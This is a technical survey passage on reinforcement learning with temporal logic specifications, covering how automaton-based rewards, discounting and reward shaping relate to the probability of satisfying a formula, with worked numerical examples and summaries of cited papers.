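The accepting frontier creates a new problem because it affects the reward but isn't part of the product state. *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio, 2020) shows this with a robot in a corridor that connects eight rooms. The robot must keep visiting two of the rooms and never enter four of the others. The formula is the patrol formula above, and its generalised automaton has only two states, one for "no violation so far" and one for failure, so the product state in the corridor is the same whichever room the robot visited last. A deterministic policy therefore always picks the same room, and the robot never patrols both.

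A policy that chose between the two rooms at random would satisfy the formula, so the failure affects only deterministic policies. But DDPG's actor is deterministic, so the same problem can occur in continuous control.

Oura and colleagues solve it by adding one bit for each accepting set to the automaton state. A bit changes from 0 to 1 when the robot visits its set, and all bits return to 0 once the robot has visited every set. The robot gets a reward only for visiting a set whose bit is 0. In the corridor, the learner can distinguish "visited the first room this round" from "visited the second", so the reward is Markovian again.

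The experiment compared three methods using Q-learning, with 100 training runs of 1,000 episodes each. Moves succeeded with probability 0.9. The proposed method learned to patrol both rooms, while the policy trained with the accepting frontier failed. An ordinary LDBA with a single accepting set also worked but learned more slowly, because it fixes the order of the visits and gives fewer rewards.

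This result conflicts with a proposition by Hasanbeig and colleagues that the frontier depends only on the current automaton state. In the corridor example, the automaton state is the same after a visit to either room but the frontier is different, so the proposition can't hold for every generalised automaton. Their proof orders the "always" parts of a formula by containment, but neither G F a nor G F b contains the other. The problem doesn't appear in their grid-world example with this formula because the automaton there has three states and distinguishes between waiting for A and waiting for B. A designer who uses the frontier should check that the automaton state determines it.

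The bits make the automaton larger. Oura and colleagues estimate that with f accepting sets, it has about (2^f − 1)/f times as many states as an ordinary LDBA for the same formula. The ratio is 1.5 for two sets and about 100 for ten.

Their guarantee is also limited. For a finite MDP and a discount factor close enough to 1, they guarantee a policy that satisfies the formula if one exists. But they count a formula as satisfied if the probability of satisfying it is above zero, so a policy that succeeds 1% of the time would qualify. They leave maximising that probability to future work.

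In *Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Motion Planning with Temporal Logic*, Cai, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) use such a record with continuous states and actions. Their product state consists of the robot's state, the automaton state and the set of accepting sets not yet visited in the current round. As before, each automaton state has its own DDPG module. They assume that at least one policy satisfies the formula with nonzero probability, and they exclude the "next" operator because it is meaningless in continuous time.

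### A new formula needs new training

Separate modules tie a policy to one formula. Abate and colleagues point out that a warehouse robot must be retrained even when only the items it has to collect change.

Splitting a formula into reusable subtasks helps, but it can make the robot shortsighted. In an example from Abate and colleagues, a robot must approach a shelf and then pick up a hammer, but a policy based only on the first subtask has no information about which shelf to approach. They train a single policy on many formulas and give it a numerical summary of what remains to be done, computed from the formulas attached to the current automaton state. They report that this policy handles new and complex formulas on which earlier methods fail. The automaton still tracks progress correctly for a formula the policy has never seen, but whether the robot acts correctly depends on how well the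 network generalises.

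## Does maximising the automaton reward maximise the chance of satisfying the formula?

Suppose policy A brings the robot to an accepting automaton state in 10 steps with probability 0.8 and otherwise fails, while policy B takes 50 steps but always succeeds. A designer who wants the robot to satisfy the formula should prefer B. But if the learner gets a reward of 1 on arrival and the discount factor is 0.99, A has an expected return of 0.8 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.72 and B only 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. B has the higher return only when the discount factor is above about 0.9944. At 0.999, for example, the returns are 0.79 for A and 0.95 for B.

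The discount factor therefore introduces a preference for speed over reliability that is not in the formula. The value at which the order reverses also depends on details unrelated to the task, such as how often the controller sends commands. If it sends them twice as often, both routes take twice as many steps, and B has the higher return only when the discount factor is above 0.9972. At the original rate, if A succeeds 99% of the time instead of 80%, the discount factor has to exceed 0.99975.

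Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no discount factor chosen in advance can guarantee that maximising the reward maximises the chance of satisfying the formula, even for the formula "eventually b". They assume a finite MDP whose states, actions and labels the designer knows, but not its transition probabilities. They construct a four-state environment where, for every combination of reward machine and discount factor, there are transition probabilities under which a policy with the highest return doesn't have the highest satisfaction probability. The proof also covers rewards that depend on the whole history, so adding memory to the reward machine doesn't help.

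In their environment, one action is a gamble that reaches the goal immediately or never. The other leads to a waiting state. From there the robot moves to the goal with a small probability at each step, so it is certain to get there eventually. If that probability is 0.001, the discount factor is 0.99 and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, waiting has an expected return of about 0.09. A gamble that succeeds 10% of the time has a higher expected return, so the learner chooses it. A larger discount factor fixes this case, but a smaller probability of leaving recreates the problem. The designer can't just reward waiting either, because if the probability of leaving were 0, the robot would wait forever.

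### Averages and recurring tasks

One alternative is to maximise the average reward per step over an infinite run, which makes any finite delay irrelevant. Alur and colleagues show that this works for "eventually b" if the robot gets 1 at every step after b first occurs. The average is then 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, so its expected value is the satisfaction probability. "Always" works similarly, with a reward of 1 at every step before the first violation. The running example, F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c, works too, because a satisfying run reaches q₂ and stays there, while any other run spends at most a finite time there.

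Recurring tasks are harder because, as Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) point out in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, their formulas don't depend on how often accepting steps occur. For the earlier recurring duty G F hall, suppose a careful policy visits the hall every tenth step without fail, while a risky one has a 0.5 chance of being there at every step and a 0.5 chance of never getting there. With a reward of 1 for each step in the hall, the careful policy averages 0.1 per step and the risky one 0.5, although their probabilities of satisfying the formula are 1 and 0.5. Ordinary discounting also favours the risky policy, however close the discount factor is to 1.

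This example conflicts with the claim by Hasanbeig and colleagues, described in the previous section, that a discount factor close enough to 1 is sufficient. The claim can't hold in general for a fixed reward per accepting visit and a constant discount factor. Alur and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier work by that group. The example is compatible with the weaker guarantee from Oura and colleagues, which is only that the probability of satisfaction is above zero.

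For G F b, Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine that reads only labels can ensure, in every environment, that maximising average reward maximises the chance of satisfying the formula. For any such machine, they construct a run in which b occurs infinitely often, as the formula requires, but so rarely that the run earns a lower average reward than one in which b is always true. They then give the higher-reward option a small chance of failing. A learner maximising average reward still chooses it, even though the other option is certain to satisfy the formula.

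### Why the Rabin rewards failed

Hahn and colleagues also found errors in the first method for learning from automata of this kind, which Sadigh and colleagues published in 2014. That method used a deterministic Rabin automaton. It defined a separate reward function for each pair of state sets in the acceptance condition, which rewarded states the run should visit infinitely often and penalised states it should visit only finitely often. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, maximising the reward for at least one pair produces such a policy.

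The counterexample is a two-by-two grid. The robot starts in one corner, the opposite corner is forbidden, and the formula requires the robot to settle in either of the other two cells. At each step the robot can rest or go, and if it goes, it moves along its row with probability p and along its column with probability 1 − p. The right policy is to go once and then rest, which always satisfies the formula.

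Each Rabin pair, however, rewards only one of the two good cells. If the robot lands in the other, the reward encourages it to leave, which risks entering the forbidden corner. The resulting policies succeed with probability 1/(2 − p) for one pair and 1/(1 + p) for the other. At p = 0.5, both succeed only two thirds of the time.

The example shows that a learner can't commit to one Rabin pair in advance. Rabin automata can still serve as a starting point, since *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022) notes that translating them into suitable Büchi automata is now easy.

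### A random stop at each accepting step

Hahn and colleagues replaced the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and added a terminal state to the product MDP. After each accepting step, the simulation jumps to the terminal state with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues. The learner maximises the probability of reaching the terminal state. A run with infinitely many accepting steps reaches it with probability 1, however far apart those steps are, while a run with only k accepting steps reaches it with probability 1 − ζᵏ.

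The second kind of run should count as a failure, so ζ has to be close to 1. For a policy that takes 20 accepting steps and then fails, the probability of reaching the terminal state is 0.88 at ζ = 0.9, 0.18 at 0.99 and 0.02 at 0.999. Hahn and colleagues prove that the policy that maximises the reward also maximises the chance of satisfying the formula if 1 − ζ is smaller than δ/f. Here δ is the difference in satisfaction probability between the best policy and the next best, and f is the largest expected number of accepting steps that any policy takes before its run settles into its final pattern.

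If some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, any ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory, but Q-learning needed a high value in an experiment by Hahn and colleagues. Their environment had two chains of states, one that ends in success and one that passes through many accepting steps before ending in failure. With 20,000 episodes of training, the chains looked equally good at low values of ζ, and the estimate for the failing chain reached its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

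At that value, the robot makes 10,000 accepting steps on average before it reaches the terminal state. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* that the rewards come very late and that learning needs long episodes.

Nothing penalises delay, either. If the robot can wait and still succeed later, waiting has the same value as acting, so a policy that picks any action with the highest value might wait forever. Hahn and colleagues' software therefore chooses at random among the best actions. Q-learning without discounting can also get stuck on wrong values, according to Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues. For example, if all its estimates start at 1, it can never lower them.

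### State-dependent discounting

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues keep discounting but make it depend on the automaton state:

- In an accepting state, the reward is 1 − γ_B, and the learner multiplies everything that follows by γ_B.
- In any other state, the reward is 0, and the learner multiplies everything that follows by γ.

Both discount factors are below 1, but γ must be much closer to 1 than γ_B. More exactly, (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) must approach 0 as γ approaches 1. The experiments used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999.

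Consider first a run that is always in an accepting state. Its return is (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1. If n other steps separate the accepting ones, the return v from an accepting state satisfies

v = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B γⁿ v, so v = (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γⁿ)

As γ approaches 1, the loss from discounting over the n steps in between becomes negligible compared with the reward, so v also approaches 1. A run with only k accepting steps has a return of at most 1 − γ_Bᵏ, which approaches 0. In the limit, every satisfying run has a return of 1 and every violating run has a return of 0, so a policy's expected return equals its probability of satisfying the formula.

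The designer can't use the limit itself, but a finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a smallest nonzero gap between their satisfaction probabilities. Once γ is high enough that every policy's return is within half that gap of its satisfaction probability, the policy with the highest return also has the highest satisfaction probability.

The table shows how the four policies above score under each objective. In the rows with constant discounting, the robot gets a reward of 1 − γ for every accepting step, and policies A and B stay in an accepting state once they reach it.

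| Objective | A: 10 steps, 80% | B: 50 steps, certain | Hall every step, 50% | Hall every tenth step, certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Discount factor 0.999 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Average reward | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| State-dependent discounting | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Satisfaction probability | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

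Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues tested the method in a grid world where the robot slipped sideways 20% of the time. The task was to reach a safe cell and stay there without entering an unsafe one. The shortest route from one corner carried a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell. After 100,000 episodes, the learned policy took a detour that succeeds with probability 1, whereas ordinary discounting can favour the shorter, riskier route.

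### The threshold depends on unknown probabilities

The proof guarantees that a high enough γ exists, but the designer can't calculate it without the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues make this point about both ζ and γ, and add that in practice people choose a large value.

With γ = 0.99999 and a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the waiting state at each step, state-dependent discounting values waiting at about 0.09, even though waiting is certain to succeed. The value is the same as before because 1 − γ and the chance of leaving are both a thousand times smaller.

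This is unlikely to be a problem for many robots. At 20 commands per second, the wait would last 14 hours on average. A task that takes one minute needs 1,200 steps. Over that many steps, a discount factor of 0.99999 reduces the return by only 1.2%, while a factor of 0.99 would reduce it to less than a hundred-thousandth of its undiscounted value. A designer who knows roughly how long the task takes can therefore choose a sensible value, but the formula doesn't supply this knowledge about the environment.

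In 2021, Alur and colleagues left open whether any translation from LTL to rewards could avoid such thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) appears to show that one can for average rewards. It presents a translation to reward machines that preserves optimal policies, and an algorithm that finds an optimal policy in the limit of infinite training. This is compatible with the negative result for G F b, which covers only machines whose sole input is labels.

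### What a learner can know after finitely many samples

Even a perfect translation of the formula into a reward leaves open how much training is enough. The usual standard is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

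Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if some fixed number of steps always settles whether it is true. "a holds now and at the next step" is finitary, but "eventually a" and "always a" are not. The running example is not finitary either, but its STL version with deadlines is, because 60 seconds of samples decide it.

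The theorem assumes a finite MDP and requires a single algorithm to work for all possible transition probabilities, with no lower bound on them. It otherwise places few restrictions on the learner, which may sample any action in any state any number of times and may return a policy that uses the whole history.

Two small environments are enough to explain the proof. In both, the robot starts in state g and must reach h without entering a trap, q. One action leads to h with probability p, the other leads to q with probability p, and otherwise the robot stays in g. The environments differ only in which action leads to h. Always choosing that action succeeds with probability 1 for any p > 0, because the robot can keep trying.

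Until the learner sees the robot leave g, it has no evidence about which environment it is in. Any policy's success probabilities in the two environments add up to 1, so no policy can be close to optimal in both. The chance of seeing no departure in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, which leads to the bound

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, the learner needs at least 16 samples if p is 0.1, about 1,600 if p is 0.001, and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The learner doesn't know p, and no number of samples is enough for every value of p. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that isn't finitary by labelling the states of a larger pair of environments to suit the formula.

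This result does not apply to discounted rewards because rare events hardly affect the return. With a discount factor of 0.99 and p at one in a million, always choosing the good action has a return of about 0.0001, and always choosing the bad one has a return of 0. A learner that outputs the bad policy is therefore within about 0.0001 of the best return, even though that policy satisfies the formula with probability 0 instead of 1. A PAC guarantee for the discounted reward thus gives little assurance that the learned policy will satisfy the formula.

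Alur and colleagues similarly prove that no PAC algorithm exists for the whole class of "always" formulas, even if the number of mistakes may grow faster than polynomially. They also prove that no translation to discounted rewards can guarantee that nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal. This result assumes that the translation doesn't use the transition probabilities and that each step of the translated problem takes at most a bounded number of steps in the original.

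A policy can have a near-optimal return and still have zero probability of satisfying the formula. Suppose a policy enters C with probability one in a million at each step. Under state-dependent discounting with γ_B = 0.99, its return for G ¬c is 0.9999, but over an infinite run it is certain to enter C and violate the formula.

Yang and colleagues also ran 15 combinations of reward scheme and learning algorithm, including the scheme by Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues. In the environment with h and q, they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001 and measured how many samples were needed for a 90% chance of a nearly optimal policy. The number rose steeply for every combination as p fell. This illustrates the theorem, but the environment came from the proof, so the experiment doesn't show how often real tasks depend on such rare events.

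### Ways around the impossibility

A deadline makes the formula finitary, and Yang and colleagues show that PAC algorithms exist for finitary formulas. If the robot has to reach h within 1,200 steps and p is one in a million, even the best policy succeeds only 0.12% of the time. Every policy is therefore within one percentage point of the best, so the learner no longer has to identify the good action. However, the designer has to choose the deadline.

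Geometric LTL, which Littman and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives each temporal operator a random deadline by making it expire with a fixed probability at every step. If "eventually" expires with probability 0.01 per step, policy A reaches the goal in time with probability 0.8 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.72 and policy B with probability 0.61, the same values as with a discount factor of 0.99. Faster policies are still favoured, but the designer now states that preference in the formula, where other people can see it. Yang and colleagues left open whether such logics are learnable.

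Eventual discounting removes the preference by applying a discount factor below 1 only at accepting steps, which earn a reward, and a factor of 1 at all others. Alur and colleagues describe the 2020 scheme by Hahn and colleagues this way. Policies A and B then get the correct values of 0.8 and 1. But a run that fails after a few accepting steps still earns some reward, so the factor at accepting steps has to be close enough to 1. The impossibility result still applies, since changing the reward doesn't give the learner more information about p.

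Knowing more about the environment helps. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues that has a PAC guarantee if the designer supplies the smallest transition probability. In the example with h and q, a learner that knows p is at least 0.001 can try one action 6,905 times and will see where it leads with probability 99.9%. Fu and Topcu's algorithm, also from 2014, instead depends on how long the environment takes to reach a steady state. A 2019 algorithm by Ashok and colleagues weakens the guarantee. The designer sets a time budget, and the algorithm reports the ε it has achieved when the time runs out. This ε may be 1, which means there is no guarantee.

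### Neural networks and continuous states

The positive results above are for finite MDPs, and the convergence proof by Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues is for Q-learning with a separate table entry for each state-action pair. A robot arm controlled by a neural network meets neither condition.

The threshold for γ is the first guarantee to fail in continuous control. It relies on a smallest gap between the satisfaction probabilities of different policies, but in continuous control these probabilities can differ by arbitrarily little. Suppose a robot can cross a room in any number of steps n, and its probability of falling is 1/n. Going slower is always safer, so no policy is best. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, the highest return comes from crossing in about 10 steps, with a 10% chance of falling. At 0.99999, it comes from crossing in about 317 steps, with a 0.3% chance. A higher discount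 factor makes the robot more likely to satisfy the formula, but no value below 1 removes the preference for speed.

A minimum transition probability is also of little use with continuous noise, because the probability of landing on any exact position is 0. The designer would need a different bound, such as one on the chance of entering a region. The negative results still apply, because an algorithm that worked in all continuous environments would have to work in ones that behave like the example with h and q.

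A discount factor close enough to 1 to represent the formula faithfully is hard to use with neural networks, because it gives the learner very little guidance towards the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, being one step closer to the goal raises a state's value by about 1%. At 0.99999, it raises the value by about 0.001%, a difference that the network's estimation error can easily exceed.

If the formula has a deadline, the designer can run the finished policy in independent test episodes and use the automaton to count the successes. As with robustness scores, the count gives a lower bound on the satisfaction probability under the test conditions. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the policy was trained, and it works for neural networks and continuous states, but it doesn't show whether a better policy exists.

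## How are sparse automaton rewards made dense?

In the running example, the robot gets a reward of 1 for each step in q₂, so it gets no reward until it has visited A and then B. A robot that drives straight in random directions has the odds given earlier, 1 in 240 for the larger circles and 1 in 3,900 for the smaller ones. If each episode lasts a minute, it needs about 4 hours on average to get its first reward with the larger circles and about 65 hours with the smaller ones. Until then, every episode has a return of 0, so the learner can't distinguish a near miss from an episode in which the robot never moved.

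Random commands usually explore even less than this. Suppose the robot drives at 2 m/s and picks a new random direction 20 times per second. After five seconds it has travelled 10 m but is typically about 1 m from where it started, because most of its movements have cancelled out.

Designers therefore add intermediate rewards, a practice known as reward shaping. These rewards can also change which policy is best.

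### A progress bonus that pays for going in circles

Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for completing the task, plus 1 for every metre the robot moves closer to its next region, with no deduction for moving away. The robot starts 1 m from the centre of A, and the centre of B is 1.41 m from the centre of A, so driving straight to A and then to B gives a total reward of at most about 3.4.

A robot that moves back and forth between 1 m and 0.5 m from A in half-metre steps receives a reward of 0.5 on every second step. With a discount factor of 0.99, doing this forever gives a discounted return of about 25, so the best policy is to never enter A.

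In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal received rewards for progress and learned to ride in circles, collecting them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma (2026) describes the experiment in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and adds this reward to each step from s to s′:

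shaping reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discounted shaping rewards over an episode of T steps sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. If Φ is 0 once the episode has ended, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy that starts in s₀, so the shaping can't change which policy is best.

With Φ = −d_A, the shuttling robot earns 0.99 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0.505 for moving from 1 m to 0.5 m and 0.99 × (−1) + 0.5 = −0.49 for moving back. With the second reward discounted by 0.99, the loop is worth 0.0199, the same as standing still at 1 m for two steps.

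The automaton provides a simple potential, based on the number of transitions left before acceptance. In the running example this number is 2 in q₀, 1 in q₁ and 0 in q₂, so the designer can set Φ to 0, 1 and 2. The dead end q₃ has no path to acceptance and gets 0. At γ = 0.99, the shaping rewards are:

| Transition | Event | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ → q₀ | Robot has not yet reached A | 0 |
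| q₀ → q₁ | Robot enters A | 0.99 |
| q₁ → q₁ | Robot is on its way to B | −0.01 |
| q₁ → q₂ | Robot enters B | 0.98 |
| q₂ → q₂ | Robot stays out of C | −0.02 |
| q₁ → q₃ | Robot enters C before B | −1 |
| q₂ → q₃ | Robot enters C after B | −2 |

When an episode ends in q₂, the software must also subtract the remaining potential of 2. Otherwise, the agent gets a bonus for ending in that state, even though the task includes no such reward.

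This potential rewards the robot for reaching A, but gives it no help in finding A. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, criticise the automatic shaping in reward machines for the same reason, because it ignores the state of the environment. A designer can fix this by including distances:

- In q₀, Φ = −(d_A + 1.41), which is the distance to A plus the distance from A to B.
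- In q₁, Φ = −d_B, with d_B measured to the centre of B.
- In q₂, Φ = 0.
- In q₃, Φ = −3.

Now the first move from (0, 0) to (0.9, 0.1), inside A, earns 1.01, while a move to (0.9, 0.5), which misses A, earns 0.51. The learner can distinguish both moves from standing still. The value for q₃ has to be low because if it were 0, the robot would get a positive shaping reward for driving into C. The best policy would still be the same, but the shaping reward would initially steer the learner toward C.

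The designer has to supply a distance for every automaton state, and straight-line distances can mislead the learner if an obstacle is in the way. Potential-based shaping is also guaranteed only to preserve which policies are optimal under the original reward. If discounting makes a fast, unreliable policy better than a slow, reliable one under that reward, as in the previous section, it will still be better after shaping.

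### Reward monitors with graded propositions

Adalat and Belardinelli replace true-or-false propositions with values between 0 and 1. Their logic, a quantitative version of LTLf, uses minimums and maximums as the robustness score does, except that "not" subtracts the value from 1. They translate each formula into a reward monitor, a finite-state machine with registers that store numbers, such as the highest value so far for "eventually". After each step, the monitor outputs the formula's current value multiplied by a weight.

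Suppose the value of *a* is 1 − d_A, where d_A is the robot's distance from A in metres, or 0 if the robot is more than 1 m away. For the formula F *a*, a robot that drives from (0, 0) through (0.9, 0.1) to (1.4, 0.6) gets 0, 0.86 and 0.86. A robot that passes beside A through (0.9, 0.5) gets 0, 0.49 and 0.49. These intermediate values give the learner feedback before its first success.

The designer has to supply a graded label for each proposition and a weight for each formula. For cart pole, the formulas are F G reach_goal with weight 2 and G balanced with weight 4. The label for reach_goal is the cart's position divided by the goal position of 2. As printed, this label has no upper limit, so a cart that overshoots to 2.4 gets a label of 1.2. The designer also sets a fixed reward, zero or negative, that replaces all other rewards once the robot violates a safety formula.

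Adalat and Belardinelli prove that the reward register holds the correct value of the formula, and claim that a memoryless policy on the product of robot and monitor is enough. But the product's state doesn't include the registers. In the example above, both robots are at (1.4, 0.6) with the monitor in the same state, yet if they stay there, one gets a reward of 0.86 per step and the other 0.49. The reward is Markovian only if the designer adds the registers to the state.

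They don't prove that the graded reward keeps the best policy of the true-or-false task, and their Mountain Car specification shows that the best policy can change. A weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it is fast enough to climb to a flag. The label for position rises from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the flag, and the episode ends when the car reaches the flag. The monitor gives a reward of 50 times the highest position label so far plus 25 times the highest velocity label so far.

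A car that has come within 0.1 units of the flag therefore receives a position reward of 47 on every later step, even if it rolls back into the valley. Reaching the flag gives a one-time reward of 50 and ends the episode. If more than a few steps remain, the car collects more total reward by turning back just before the flag.

The experiments compared graded monitors with true-or-false monitors and with conventional rewards, which were mostly the ones supplied with each environment. For the six control tasks, each with ten training runs, the table gives the average degree of task completion over all training episodes:

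| Task | Conventional reward | True-or-false monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Cart pole | 44.7% | 30.9% | 33.3% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.8% | 7.4% | 14.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 57.5% | 43.4% | 45.6% |

The graded monitor did better than the true-or-false one on every task, but some comparisons are unequal. In Acrobot, where a two-link pendulum has to swing its tip up to a target height, the graded specification also rewards upward speed and puts five times as much weight on height. In Pendulum, the true-or-false label for "upright" requires the cosine of the angle to be exactly 1, which almost never happens with continuous angles. Cart pole and Bipedal Walker are fairer tests because both monitors use the same formulas and weights. The graded monitor did better by 2 percentage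 points on Cart pole and 7 on Bipedal Walker.

The Mountain Car result is also weaker than it looks. Completion is measured by the position label at the end of the episode. All three averages correspond to positions near the bottom of the valley, where the car starts, so few training episodes can have ended at the flag.

Graded distances didn't help in small grid worlds. Adalat and Belardinelli explain that Manhattan distance ignores obstacles and draws the agent into unproductive areas, so they used true-or-false labels in most of these environments.

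### Learning from failed episodes

Hindsight experience replay gets more information from the existing reward instead of adding a new one. The policy takes the goal as an input. After a failed episode, the software stores a second copy of the episode with the goal changed to the state the robot reached. This copy counts as a success, and what the network learns about reaching one position can help it reach others.

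Olivieri and colleagues combined this with counterfactual experiences, an earlier technique for reward machines. Because the software runs the automaton, it can replay any recorded movement as if the automaton had been in a different state. In the running example, the robot that passes beside A gets no reward for entering B, but the same movement completes the task when replayed from q₁. The learner can therefore learn how to reach B before it has ever reached A.

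For each real trajectory, the method makes one copy per automaton state and then applies hindsight to the copies. With four automaton states, it adds eight artificial trajectories. Besides the formula, the designer has to list the constants that describe the goal, such as its coordinates, to specify what the software can change.

Olivieri and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car with continuous throttle and steering. They compared four versions of the DDPG algorithm over 20 runs each: alone, with counterfactual experiences, with hindsight, and with both. In the two easier tasks, the car had to pass one or two checkpoints and then reach a point. In the two harder tasks, it also had to park with the correct heading.

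On the hardest task, which required visiting two checkpoints in either order before parking, only the version with both techniques learned a successful policy. Olivieri and colleagues also raised the batch size for this task from 256 to 1,024, because otherwise the algorithms learned nothing useful. On a simulated two-joint arm, no version had the best success rate throughout, although the version with both techniques learned faster on two of three tasks.

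Neither technique changes the reward for the real goal, but the paper doesn't prove that the learner still finds the best policy. Adalat and Belardinelli warn that hindsight replay may bias the learner's value estimates. Suppose an action leads to a certain position only 10% of the time. Hindsight replay makes that position the goal only in episodes where the robot got there, so in the relabelled data the action seems to reach it every time.

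### Separating subgoals from safety

Hindsight needs goals that the robot can reach, but "stay out of C" isn't a place to go. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, therefore treat the two kinds of requirement differently:

1. They translate the formula into a deterministic Büchi automaton.
2. For each automaton state, they collect the conditions that lead to a dead end. Their negations form the safety condition for that state.
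3. The remaining transitions out of the state provide its subgoals, which become an input to the policy. Hindsight replay can then replace them with places the robot actually reached.
4. One network estimates the return, and another estimates the lowest safety margin from the current step on. The robot takes the action with the highest estimated return among those whose estimated margin is above 0.

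In the running example, the subgoal is A in q₀ and B in q₁, and the safety condition is always to stay out of C. The designer must specify which propositions are subgoals, their coordinates, and a numerical margin for each safety condition.

Manganaris and colleagues tested the method on a simulated point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot called Ant, with five training runs of 5 million steps for each task. One of the two baselines, the Logical Options Framework, trains a separate policy for each subgoal and gives a penalty of 1,000 for each unsafe step. The other combines a reward machine with counterfactual experiences and shaping rewards. These are the success rates for Ant:

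| Task | Automaton Constrained Q-Learning | Logical Options Framework | Reward machine with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order | 98.8% | 91.2% | 1.2% |
| Two goals in any order | 98.8% | 76.2% | 2.5% |
| One goal, avoiding a region | 85.0% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| Two goals in order, avoiding a region until the first | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Two goals repeatedly, avoiding a region | 77.5% | 0% | 0% |

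For the last task, an episode counted as a success if the robot completed at least one round in 1,000 steps and was never unsafe.

The reward machine with shaping had a success rate below 4% in 14 of the 15 combinations of robot and task. This supports the earlier point that rewards for automaton progress don't help a robot find the next region. Removing hindsight from the new method cut its average success rate on all tasks except the repeating one from 91.5% to 12.9%.

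The method was less reliable on the point mass, although that is the simplest robot. When the point mass had to avoid a region until it reached the first goal, the success rate was 60%, with a standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points across five training runs. Three runs that always succeeded and two that always failed would produce these numbers.

Manganaris and colleagues also trained a policy for a six-joint arm that had to visit three points in a cabinet without touching the wall or the table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated test episodes. They then ran it on the real arm but don't give a success rate for those runs.

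The method provably converges to the best policy for its constrained problem, but only for finite sets of states and actions. The constraint applies to the expected lowest margin, so, as with expected robustness, a noisy policy can meet it and still enter the forbidden region in some episodes. The method excludes formulas such as F G *a* because they have no deterministic Büchi automaton.

### Changing the rewards during training

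*Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) automates the changes a designer might make to the rewards when a robot keeps getting stuck at the same point. As Bahrpeyma describes the method, the learner gets rewards for progress through the automaton, and the software revises them when the measured success rate falls below a threshold. Someone therefore has to choose the threshold as well as the formula.

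Bahrpeyma reports a proof that the best policy under the revised rewards eventually makes as much progress on the task as possible, but notes that this policy can differ from the best one for the original reward. For example, if progress means the average number of completed stages, a policy that always reaches A but never B scores 1. A policy that completes both stages in 40% of episodes and neither in the rest scores 0.8, even though only this second policy ever satisfies the formula.

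The potential used for shaping can also change over time without altering the optimal policy, provided that the potentials still cancel. If the potential changes from Φₖ to Φₖ₊₁ after a step, the shaping reward for that step must be γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s). Bahrpeyma compared 21 entries for methods that revise an added reward during training. None of the methods that based these revisions on measured performance had a proof that the optimal policy stays exactly the same.

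### Soft labels and differentiable simulators

A differentiable simulator calculates how a small change in a command would change the robot's later states. The learner can then use the slope of the reward to improve each command directly, instead of comparing many random attempts. True-or-false labels make this impossible, because the label stays the same as the robot approaches region A and changes only when the robot crosses the border.

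*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) therefore replaces the labels with smooth ones. The paper acknowledges that a differentiable simulator is a strong requirement, but considers smooth labels a minor addition. A label such as "the light is red" can usually be smoothed if it depends on position, speed or time. If the light is a separate system that switches abruptly, the simulation is already non-differentiable.

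A common way to smooth a label is a sigmoid function, such as 1/(1 + e^((d_A − 0.2)/h)) for region A. The designer has to choose the softness h:

| Distance to centre of A | True-or-false label | h = 0.1 m | h = 0.3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 m (border) | changes here | 0.50 | 0.50 |
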